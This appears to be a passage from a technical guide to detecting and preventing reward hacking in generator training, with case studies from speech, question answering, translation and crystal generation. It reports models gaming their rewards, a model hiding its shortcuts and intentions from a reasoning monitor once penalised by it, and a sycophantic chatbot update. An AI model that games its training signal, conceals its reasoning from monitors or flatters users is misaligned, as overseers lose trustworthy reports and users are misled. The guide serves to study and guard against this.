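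In these examples the designers wanted the recogniser to fail. A score can also reward evasion when they want the opposite. Designers often subtract a penalty whenever a classifier finds a fault, such as an artifact in an image, an insult in a reply or a shortcut in a piece of work. They think of the penalty as a quality metric, but it depends on what the classifier notices. Leaving false alarms aside,

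share of outputs penalised = share with the fault × share of those faults that the classifier notices

Suppose 40% of a generator's outputs have the fault and the classifier catches 90% of those, so 36% of outputs are penalised. Halving the number of faulty outputs would reduce this to 18%, but so would keeping every fault and hiding half of the ones the classifier now catches. The score improves equally either way, and optimisation will tend to favour whichever change is easier for the generator.

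Designers can check for hidden evasion metrics by asking, for each term in a score, whether the generator would score higher if the classifier behind it got worse. If so, the term rewards evasion as well as quality. The term can still be useful, because a strong classifier misses few faults. But designers need to know how many it misses, which they can't work out from the score.

Developers can also add a hidden evasion metric to a score by accident. Suppose they penalise a language model for taking shortcuts, using a classifier that happens to read the model's written reasoning as well as its finished work. The model can then avoid some of the penalty by taking the same shortcuts without mentioning them. It would openly discuss fewer shortcuts, which on its own would look like an improvement, but its reasoning would become a less reliable record of what it was doing.

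## Watching for gaming during training and deciding when to stop

Developers cannot tell from a rising combined score which qualities the generator has lost. They need to take other measurements during training to find out while they can still act, and they need to decide before training which results will make them stop.

### A speech generator that lost its intonation

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a Korean text-to-speech generator for call-centre dialogue. Automatic metrics for prosody are unreliable, so their reward contained only two measures of how easily a machine could transcribe the speech:

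R = 1/(0.6/Uc + 0.4/Ul)

Uc falls as the character error rate (CER) rises. CER is like the word error rate, but it counts errors in characters instead of words. Ul falls as a speech recogniser assigns lower probability to the intended text. Both lie between 0 and 1, and R is their weighted harmonic mean.

Listeners judged naturalness by hearing two anonymous samples at a time and choosing the one with the better pitch and flow. Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, summarise their choices.

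| Version | CER | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO with the reward above | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity added | 42.63% | 879 |
| Human preferences, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Human preferences, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Human preferences, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

GRPO produced the lowest error rate of any system in the comparison, including three commercial ones, but also the lowest listener rating. It was rated 396 points below the earlier version, which on the usual Elo scale means that listeners would choose the earlier version about 91% of the time. The pitch range of the GRPO speech had narrowed until it was nearly monotone. The harmonic mean did not prevent this, because neither of its metrics measured pitch.

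Shin and colleagues then added a third metric, the voice's similarity to the target speaker, and changed the weights to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Similarity rose, but the generator often failed to end its utterances, and the error rate reached 42.63%. Listeners still rated this version above the monotone one, perhaps because they were judging pitch and flow rather than accuracy.

The last three rows come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on pairs of outputs where a person has marked the better one. Each round used 200 new pairs. DPO started from the original model, so it was an alternative to GRPO, not a repair of the model GRPO had damaged. The paper's text says the rating rose in the first round, but its table shows a rating below the starting model's. The third round did worse than the second, so even training on human judgements needed a stopping point.

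The test was small, with 50 phrases and 596 votes from 27 listeners. If the votes were spread evenly over the nine rated systems, each took part in about 130 comparisons. With that many comparisons, chance could not plausibly produce a gap of 396 points, but it could easily produce the second preference round's 40-point lead over the starting model. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain, because if the phrases averaged 40 characters, the fall from 2.90% to 2.20% amounts to 14 characters.

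Other speech developers have met similar problems. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) reports that rewarding content alone typically produces flat speech, while pushing too hard for style makes the words less accurate. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes training a generator to imitate experts who speak slowly to older adults. GRPO led the generator to insert too many pauses and stretch its speech, and older listeners gave the result one of the lowest ratings. The reward model gave generated speech about 3.5 to 3.7 and real recordings only 2.7. Before trusting any score, developers can use it to compare the generator's output with the human examples it is supposed to imitate. If the output scores higher, the score may be rewarding an exaggeration.

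Adding a suitable metric can improve the quality it measures. *EmphTTS* (Li, Silas and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator rewarded for stressing the right words, as well as for accuracy and speaker similarity. A separate detector's score for emphasis rose from 0.67 to 0.75, and the word error rate on a general test fell from 4.82% to 3.30%. Listeners' ratings of how human the speech sounded did not change. Less could go wrong here than in the Korean study, because Li and colleagues trained only the part of the generator that sets the length of the speech.

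*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) combined content, duration, diversity and prosody in one reward. It kept dialect samples out of the first phase of training because the reward did not yet measure dialect, then added them later with a metric for dialect. Any developer who knows which prompts depend on an unmeasured quality can take the same precaution.

### What to record

Before training, developers should fix a set of prompts and save the original generator's outputs for them as the baseline for all later measurements. They should then log the average and spread of each component metric separately, because the combined score can hide a fall in one metric behind a rise in another. They also need these values if the weights in the combined score adapt during training.

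Some indicators of dimensions the score leaves out take almost no computation. For text, these include the length of each response, the share of responses that reach the length limit, the share that contain no answer, and the number of different word pairs divided by the total, which falls as the text grows repetitive. For speech, they include duration, the proportion of silence and the range of pitch. A speaker whose pitch mostly stays between 150 and 250 hertz covers about 8.8 semitones, and one who stays between 180 and 220 covers about 3.5. Logging the pitch range would probably have exposed the problem in the Korean generator long before a listening test.

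Sahoo and Shenk (2026) found in *Better Call Reward* that the choice of indicator matters. They trained a language model to answer yes-or-no legal questions but deliberately rewarded only the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the model stopped giving answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%.

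During training they also logged correctness without rewarding it, counting a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0. The average stayed nearly flat because right and wrong answers both became rarer. In the test results, the model went from about 50% right and 40% wrong, an average of 0.10, to 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong, an average of about 0.04. A chart of the share of missing answers would have made the collapse obvious.

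Another of their diagnostics was meant to detect responses that looked expert without being correct. It depended almost entirely on length, which was also rewarded, so its score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 and could no longer separate good responses from bad ones. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic should not share features with the reward. Length was still worth logging. The average response grew from 136 tokens to about 250, against a limit of 256, and the model had been told to put its answer last. The limit may therefore have cut off many responses before the answer, but only a test with a higher limit could show whether it did.

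Indicators miss faults that nobody thought of, so developers also have to read, watch or listen to samples at fixed intervals. A useful batch contains outputs for the same prompts each time, the highest-scoring outputs, and some whose component scores disagree. Mixing in unlabelled outputs from the original generator keeps reviewers from seeing progress only because they expect it. Twenty random samples have an 88% chance of including a fault that affects one output in ten, but only a 33% chance of including one that affects one in fifty. Reaching 95% for the rarer fault takes 150 samples.

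Developers can also test the score itself. Wang and colleagues describe evaluator stress tests, in which developers change either the formatting or the substance of outputs from the current generator. If the score changes a lot when the formatting changes but only a little when the content is damaged, recent gains may be cosmetic. They also describe a signal inside the generator, where the size of the final layer's activations drops as it begins to produce a high-scoring template regardless of the prompt.

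Each of these indicators should become a reward term only if something else replaces it as a check. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a monitor of a model's written reasoning lost much of its value after its verdict became part of the training, because the model hid its intentions and continued to hack. Choosing checkpoints by an indicator also puts some optimisation pressure on it, so the evaluation before release needs measures that were not used in these decisions.

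### A reward that rose while accuracy fell

Verma trained a language model with four billion parameters to answer questions by searching. The reward was a weighted sum of five parts. Two earned credit: F1, which measures how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one, and grounding, which measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer. The other three were penalties for using many searches, repeating searches and issuing malformed commands.

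At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had climbed to about 0.50 and grounding was around 88%, but accuracy had dropped to 19.9%. At step 1,302, the responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the run collapsed. Verma's text places the turning point at that step, but the results table shows that accuracy had started falling at least 300 steps earlier. Verma first suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the collapse recurred at step 1,416.

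A wrong answer could earn full credit for grounding and avoid every penalty, and Verma found this easier for the agent to learn than being right. The repair was to multiply the behavioural terms by a gate:

reward = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·(grounding − penalties)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x). The factor F1·σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. The agent can no longer gain from good behaviour unless its answer is at least partly correct, and Verma reports that the hacking stopped. The factor also cancels penalties when the answer is completely wrong, so the agent is not penalised for wasteful searching in those cases.

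Verma's later comparisons make the diagnosis less certain. Another run without the gate did not collapse, though it performed worse than the gated version. A run that rewarded only F1 collapsed around step 600, after the agent began to search excessively. The linear sum therefore made decline more likely but did not guarantee a collapse, and removing all the behavioural terms did not prevent one.

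This case also shows that small tests can mislead. Verma first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per subject, with a margin of error of about ±16 percentage points. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on a small set of trivia questions but 55.6% when the test had 500. Two 500-question evaluations of the same model then gave overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma had not resolved the discrepancy. Differences in the search tool's description, how the program extracted answers or the questions themselves could be responsible, so a stopping rule needs a test that keeps all of these the same at every check.

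### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the first careful measurements of how quality changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used the score from a large reward model instead and called it the gold score. They trained smaller proxy reward models to imitate the large one, then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score typically rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

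They measured how far the language model had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·ln d)

The constant α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors offset that improvement as optimisation continues. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to samples of up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

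With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at a d of 2, or about 150 candidates. Halving β moves it to a d of 4, or about 24 million candidates, which is more than anyone would generate. A moderate improvement in the reward model can therefore make over-optimisation irrelevant for this method. With reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). In both cases, developers can estimate α and β only by measuring true quality, or a good substitute, at several points.

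*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, studied rewards in which a language model checks each response against a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another developer graded the same responses. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

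The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for periodic checks but not for every training output. It also has its own biases. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias would shift the stronger judge's whole curve up or down but could not make it fall while the other judge's curve rose. Errors that grow as the writing style changes could cause such a fall, so the researchers also examined the criteria on which the judges disagreed and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

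Their remedy was to leave out a random part of the criteria at each step. With about half left out, the average score on science questions late in training was 57.4%, compared with 50.4% without the change. But the ordinary run had peaked at 67.5%, so keeping its checkpoint from around step 200 would have given a better model than the remedy gave late in training, even allowing for some luck in the highest of many noisy readings.

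Some runs have no useful rise. In the first three checks of the legal experiment, accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. Developers should therefore always include the original generator among the candidates when they choose which version to keep.

### Rules for stopping

The simplest rule is to stop training at a fixed step, but this requires knowing in advance when gaming will begin, and an earlier run is a weak guide to when that will happen. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs show it. Models that hacked more before training sometimes took longer to reach that point, and the same model reached it at very different times under different training set-ups.

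A stopping rule based on a held-out score adapts to each run. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a shared computing platform and stopped any reinforcement-learning run whose held-out score fell at two consecutive checks, keeping the best checkpoint. The rule caught 99.3% of the runs that were gaming their reward, with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. Stopping every run at a fixed point caught all of them, but with a false-alarm rate of 64.5%. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3%, because the loss levels off in healthy runs too.

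Checking after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%. But Zhang and colleagues built their simulation so that healthy runs improve to the end and gaming runs peak and then decline, which suits this rule well.

Real runs often reach a plateau, where the rule would be much less reliable. If quality is constant and each check has independent random error, three consecutive results are in falling order one time in six. Over ten checks, the chance of seeing two consecutive declines at least once is about 77%. Stopping on a plateau does little harm unless the run would have improved later. To avoid stopping there, developers can require the score to fall below its best value by more than the margin of error twice. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall of five percentage points between two checks, each check needs about 1,600 test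 questions if accuracy is near 50% and the questions are new each time. Reusing the same questions usually reduces the number needed.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule that needs no measurement of true quality during training. They represent a system's behaviour as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. Any reward function then has a direction in which it rises fastest. Suppose that the directions of the proxy and the true reward are at most an angle θ apart. Early in training, behaviour moves straight in the proxy's direction, so both rewards rise if θ is less than 90°. Once the system reaches the limits of what is possible, it has to turn, and each further move gains less. When it has turned by more than 90° − θ, the true reward may be falling. The rule is therefore to stop when

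gain in proxy reward per unit of distance < sin θ × the steepest possible gain

If θ is 10°, training can continue until gains have slowed to 17% of their steepest rate, but it has to stop at 50% if θ is 30° and at 87% if θ is 60°. A designer who trusts the score less therefore has to stop after a smaller slowdown.

Across 30,400 tests in small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3%. The rule prevented every such fall, but it also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. Its guarantee holds only if the true angle is no larger than the upper limit assumed for θ. A text or speech generator has far too many possible situations for an exact calculation, so the rule is more useful as general guidance to be cautious than as a procedure to follow.

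Quick indicators work best in a two-stage rule, in which an alarm pauses the run and a slower check decides whether to end it. For the Korean generator, the developers might have decided to synthesise the same 50 phrases every few hundred steps and pause if the range of pitch fell by a fifth. Listeners would then make 100 comparisons between the current and original versions. If they preferred the original in at least 60, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time, the developers would return to the last checkpoint that had passed. Writing the rule down beforehand matters because a rising reward makes it tempting to explain an alarm away.

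### Budgets for drift

Developers can also limit how far the generator moves from its starting distribution, through a KL penalty or by stopping when the KL divergence reaches a set value. This requires no judge of quality during training, but to set the limit well, developers need to know how much drift is safe for this particular score.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise it at any given distance from the starting model. They warned that this result could depend on their training settings, and later evidence is mixed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all left about as much reward hacking as no penalty. In *SAGE* (2026), models trained without a penalty got higher training rewards but did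 substantially worse in the final evaluation.

One reason for the disagreement may be how heavy-tailed the reward's errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that loosening a KL penalty can lead to very high true quality if the errors are light-tailed. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some models can get an extremely high reward within the KL limit and be no better than the starting model. Kwa et al. found that the reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, but they expect that other sources of reward may not be.

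The penalty also ignores the direction of a change, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, and a harmful habit can take up very little of the budget. Suppose that 1% of a generator's responses use some trick and training raises this to 50%. The smallest KL divergence that allows such a change is

0.5·ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.6

per response. Spread over a response of 250 tokens, that is about 0.006 per token, which would look negligible in a log that reports averages per token. In the legal experiment, accuracy had already fallen from 50% to 33% when the logged divergence was only 0.007.

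Too tight a budget can also do harm. In a controlled test in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a strong penalty reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% because it held the model to the starting model's mix of good and bad ways to earn the reward. The penalty helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach without it.

A distance budget set for one method does not carry over to another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Developers can set a budget most safely by doing a pilot run with the same generator, reward and training method, measuring quality at several distances, and choosing a limit below the distance where quality peaks. If any of the three changes, they need a new pilot.

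### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Each of the signs below can also appear in a healthy run, so it is a reason to investigate before deciding to stop.

| Warning sign | What it may mean | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component rises while another falls | The generator is trading a harder quality for an easier one | The latest prompts are harder, or the fall is brief | Score the fixed prompts again and wait one more check |
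| The training judge's score rises while a stronger judge's falls | The generator has learned the training judge's preferences | The stronger judge misreads a new style, or the test is too small | Read the outputs on which they disagree most |
| The total jumps within a few steps | The generator has found a shortcut | It has learned a required format, or someone changed the data or scoring code | Compare reward profiles from before and after |
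| Length climbs towards the limit | Padding earns reward | Harder problems need longer answers | Raise the limit and check whether quality improves |
| More responses lack an answer | Answering earns nothing | The limit cuts answers off, or the program fails to recognise them | Read the ends of the responses |
| Openings or phrases repeat across prompts | A template earns reward everywhere | The prompts ask for the same format | Try prompts of a different kind |
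| The range of pitch narrows | Speech is becoming monotone | Training has removed erratic jumps in pitch | Have listeners compare it with the original |
| Pauses and durations grow | The generator is exaggerating a slow style | The intended audience needs slower speech | Ask listeners from that audience |
| Colours oversaturate or artifacts spread | The image generator is exploiting its reward model | The prompts call for a vivid style | View images for plain prompts |
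| Outputs score higher than human examples | The score rewards an exaggeration | The human examples are noisy or unsuitable | Compare the two without labels |
| An evasion metric rises sharply | The output is damaged, or the recogniser is weak | The generator has removed only what it should | Check quality and try a stronger recogniser |
| KL divergence grows while the score stays flat | The generator is drifting without benefit | It is rewording its output harmlessly | Read samples from both ends of the flat stretch |

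## Judging the finished generator by measures it was not trained on

After training, developers have to decide whether the generator has improved. They need held-out evaluators for this, but these may still make the same mistakes as the training metric.

### What makes an evaluator independent

Suppose that developers select outputs by one metric, M1, and evaluate them with another, M2. Each metric equals the true quality plus an error unrelated to quality, and all of these follow normal distributions. Selecting for a high M1 then inflates M2 as well:

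inflation of M2 = ρ·(σ2/σ1)·(inflation of M1)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors, and σ1 and σ2 are their standard deviations. If quality and both errors have the same variance and ρ is 0.5, outputs that score 2 points higher on M1 are on average 1 point better in quality but score 1.5 points higher on M2, so M2 overstates the improvement by 50%.

Developers cannot estimate ρ from the scores alone, since two metrics may agree because both are right. They also need outputs whose quality people have judged. Without these, they can still look for reasons why the errors might coincide. Metrics trained on the same human ratings may share those raters' habits, and similar neural networks may respond to the same surface features. Metrics with different data and methods can also lack the same information; two that use only a transcript, for instance, cannot detect a monotone voice.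 Retraining a speaker verifier on anonymised speech changes only its data, though that was enough to expose some weak anonymisers. The listeners who disliked the monotone Korean speech differed from its reward in data, method and available information.

Agreement among metrics can also be misleading because it depends on the range of quality in the test. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) scored about 80,000 machine translations with three metrics that need no reference translation. The metrics' scores correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.87, mainly because all three separated usable translations from broken ones. On another set, containing the translations that people had rated best, their correlations with the human scores were only 0.50, 0.17 and 0.07. A finished generator's outputs are mostly usable, so a final evaluator has to distinguish good outputs from slightly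 better ones.

### How selection by one metric inflates others

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use "metric interference" to mean evaluating a translation system with a metric that influenced its outputs, or with a related metric. They had a seven-billion-parameter language model produce 20 Chinese translations of each English text. They then used a metric to score each translation as if the others were reference translations, and selected the one with the best average score.

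These metrics included COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, and BLEURT, a similar neural metric. The table compares the selected translations with the model's ordinary output. The last two rows use simpler metrics, which count the sequences of characters (chrF) or words (BLEU) that a translation shares with a human reference.

| Metric | Ordinary output | Selected by COMET | Selected by BLEURT |
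|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| COMETKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
| xCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 |

A developer who selected translations by COMET and then checked them with xCOMET or MetricX would have concluded that the translations had improved, even though both overlap metrics fell. Lower overlap scores do not prove the translations got worse, because a good translation can use different words from the reference. Earlier studies had found that people prefer translations selected in this way to ordinary output. So the selection may have improved the translations, but by less than COMET indicated.

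To isolate the exaggeration, Pombal and colleagues replaced the model with a version ten times larger, a change that involved no metric. COMET and chrF then moved in the same direction for more than 70% of the texts. After selection by COMET, they still agreed for about 63%, but for roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. These texts caused the disagreement between the averages. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. In ordinary comparisons, people prefer a system with a lead of that size about 95% of the time.

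Selection by BLEURT, in which COMET played no part, distorted COMET's scores in the same way but less strongly. The researchers also found the distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings from a 2024 translation contest. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with chrF, because human raters do not penalise a translation merely for differing from a reference.

Language models used as judges had the same problem. When one such judge, Prometheus 2, selected Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and their chrF score from 49.80 to 46.99.

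Interference was much milder when a metric selected training data instead of outputs. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three metrics. Each of the three models trained on metric-selected data had eight scores from metrics other than the one that chose its data, and 22 of these 24 scores were better than those of the model trained on random data. With COMETKiwi as the filter, even chrF rose, from 24.36 to 26.57.

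The filters kept fewer than one example in a hundred, a stricter selection than choosing one translation in 20. The difference in results probably arises because the filters selected training examples rather than finished translations. A model trained on filtered data learns from many examples whose errors partly cancel, and its outputs are not then chosen by a metric that overrates some of them. But each filter still gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected, so the metrics can show that filtering helped but not which filter was best.

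### Correcting an inflated score

When only automatic metrics are available, developers can try to estimate what the inflated score would have been without interference. The method that Pombal and colleagues propose, MINTADJUST, has three steps:

1. Collect translations from a system that no metric has optimised, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores. They used a random forest, which averages many small decision trees.
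3. Score the suspect system's translations with the other metrics, and replace their COMET scores with the model's predictions.

The method was tested on a system from the 2024 contest that had used COMET to select its translations. Automatic metrics had ranked this system first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters had not. The test measure was soft pairwise accuracy, which for each pair of systems is 1 minus the absolute difference between two p-values, one from the human ratings and one from the metric. It therefore reflects both which system wins and how clearly.

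| Score used to rank the systems | All pairs with the suspect system | Pairs with other strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, corrected | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Switching to a single related metric was no better than keeping the inflated one. The correction made no difference overall but helped slightly among strong systems. A variant that used only metrics with access to a reference translation reached 0.866 across all pairs, but it was the best of 18 variants on the same test data, so that figure is probably too high.

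The correction can remove only errors that the other metrics do not share. If all the metrics overrate the same fluent mistranslation, the predicted score will also be too high. The correction is a reasonable way to compare systems before a human evaluation, but it is not reliable enough to replace one.

### Provisional and final rankings of translation systems

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest, and in 2025 it published an automatic ranking as provisional and a human one as final. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) describe the automatic one, AutoRank. It usually combined five scores: two from language models acting as judges and three from trained metrics. For each metric, the organisers rescaled a system's score x as

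z = (x − median)/(highest score − 25th percentile)

They averaged the results and converted them to a scale on which 1 is best. They warned that some entrants had optimised their systems for these metrics, and that the human results would replace the ranking.

For the final ranking, professional translators marked errors in each translation and, for most language pairs, also scored it from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compares this human ranking with the automatic one. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with seven billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Its developers had trained it through GRPO, with a reward that included a larger version of one AutoRank metric and a judge of the same type as another. Human raters put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14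 of 16 language pairs.

| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, AutoRank | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AutoRank | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 | 4.0 | 83.8 |
| Czech | 1.0 | 87.1 | 3.4 | 88.7 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 80.2 | 4.4 | 83.4 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 60.6 |
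| Bhojpuri | 11.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 94.9 |

Although Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained on metrics, it really was better than Gemini into Chinese, and it came top in ten language pairs among open systems of up to 20 billion parameters. But its automatic scores did not show where it was weak, except in Bhojpuri, where the organisers had used only a variant of chrF.

The score for Egyptian Arabic is probably low because systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead. Metrics that estimate quality without a reference usually have no information about which language the user asked for. The organisers had named the target language in the instructions to the two judges, and one of them, GPT-4.1, scored six other systems above Shy-hunyuan-MT, but averaging its scores with the other metrics hid this warning sign.

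The human evaluation had weaknesses too. Because it was expensive, the organisers used AutoRank to choose which systems people would judge, so a system that the metrics underrated might be left out. The correlation between annotators ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic to 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. After some annotators penalised Serbian translations for using the Latin alphabet, a researcher re-annotated 40 documents. Gemini's score fell only slightly, from 89.3 to 87.4, but Claude 4's fell from 85.9 to 63.2.

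For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) announced that it would publish no preliminary automatic ranking and that people would evaluate every system except obviously broken ones. The contest's human results include a direct test of selection by metrics. Kanojia and colleagues had 26 combinations of model and prompt translate 3,277 documents, and used metrics to choose one translation of each. Their first version chose 154 translations that a language detector labelled as being in the wrong language, nine of them mistakenly. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. They then subtracted a penalty for the wrong language, which removed all 154.

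They submitted the improved selection to the contest. Human raters scored it within 2 points of the strongest systems where the metrics had selected a translation by one of the leading general-purpose models, but 14 to 17 points lower where the metrics had selected one by a smaller model specialised in translation. The strongest systems scored about the same on both groups of documents, so differences between the documents do not explain the gap.

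The selected translations were meant to serve as references for evaluating other systems. GPT-5.5 ranked first by chrF against these references, but human raters ranked it eighth. GPT-5.5 had written 23% of the references, so they were not an independent standard for judging it.

Language models used as judges may be better final evaluators than the older trained metrics. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested both in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, using eight human-rated translations of each text from the 2025 contest. For translations into Russian, trained metrics picked the best one 11% to 17.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Language models that compared two translations at a time and counted wins did so up to 37% of the time.

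The old metrics may have performed so badly partly because some 2025 systems had been optimised for them. The new judges could lose accuracy in the same way. Wu and colleagues used one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to select the translations they submitted, so it is no longer a held-out evaluator of that submission.

### A crystal generator and a physics calculation

Materials science has an evaluator that does not depend on human taste. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues, 2026) describes using GRPO to train a generator that proposes crystal structures. A useful proposal is new, differs from the generator's other proposals and is stable enough to exist. Stability depends on the energy above the hull, which is roughly how much energy a structure could release by changing into known materials made of the same elements.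 The benchmark counts a structure as metastable if this energy is at most 0.1 electronvolts per atom.

To make training affordable, a neural network estimated the energies. The generator exploited five versions of the reward in turn:

| What the reward measured | What the generator learned to produce | How the researchers responded |
|---|---|---|
| How little a structure moves when it settles | Structures that barely move but have implausible energies | Rewarded low energy instead |
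| Energy released when the elements combine | Strongly bound fluorides, less stable than known alternatives | Switched to energy above the hull |
| Energy above the hull, with no lower limit | Compounds that the network wrongly placed far below the hull | Gave no extra credit below the hull |
| The same, with a limit | Compounds with few known materials to compare against | Withheld credit if there were fewer than 12 comparisons |
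| The same, with credit withheld | Pure elements in new arrangements | Penalised every single-element structure |

The last exploit also inflated the benchmark score. Without the final guard, the share of structures counted as metastable, unique and new rose from 13.4% to 37.6%, but more than half of those were pure elements, such as magnesium in an unfamiliar packing. The number of compounds that met all three criteria rose from 329 to 437 out of 2,500 structures. With the guard, the share reached 45.5%, and all but four of the successes were compounds.

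Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that the reward and the benchmark overlap. Both score novelty and uniqueness, and the network that estimated energies for the reward is one of three that the benchmark uses. When the researchers removed novelty and uniqueness from the reward, the share still reached 39.3%, preserving about 80% of the full gain. That test did not address the shared network, so they also used density functional theory, a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics that played no part in the reward or the benchmark.

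The calculation confirmed 63 of 67 claims of metastability, including 20 of the 22 from the final generator. If those 22 were a fair sample, the true rate for that generator is probably between 72% and 97%. The sample covered only structures with enough known materials for comparison. For 21 others, the calculated energies agreed with the network's, but the calculation could not determine whether the structures were stable. Although it used a very different method from the reward, its reference data also lacked the competing materials. About 23.5% of the final generator's successes are of this kind.

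The individual results are also more mixed than the headline:

| Result | Original generator | Original, with selection | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures that pass basic checks | 94.1% | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Metastable, unique and new | 13.4% | 7.7% | 45.5% |
| Stable, unique and new, out of 2,500 | 8 | 72 | 7 |

Training greatly increased the yield of metastable candidates but not of fully stable ones, and more of the output failed basic checks. A laboratory looking for the most stable new materials would do better to select from the original generator's output.

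The test of selection should also have been fairer on the main measure. The researchers kept the 2,500 most stable structures from a pool of 47,795, which was close to the 48,000 that the generator produced in training. Ranking by stability alone favoured known materials. At the original rate of 13.4%, the pool would have contained about 6,400 metastable, unique and new structures, enough to fill the 2,500 places if the selection had also checked for novelty.

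The original generator needs about 7.5 attempts for each success, and the trained one needs 2.2. Training used 48,000 structures, so it reduces the total number generated only after about 9,100 successes.

### An update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

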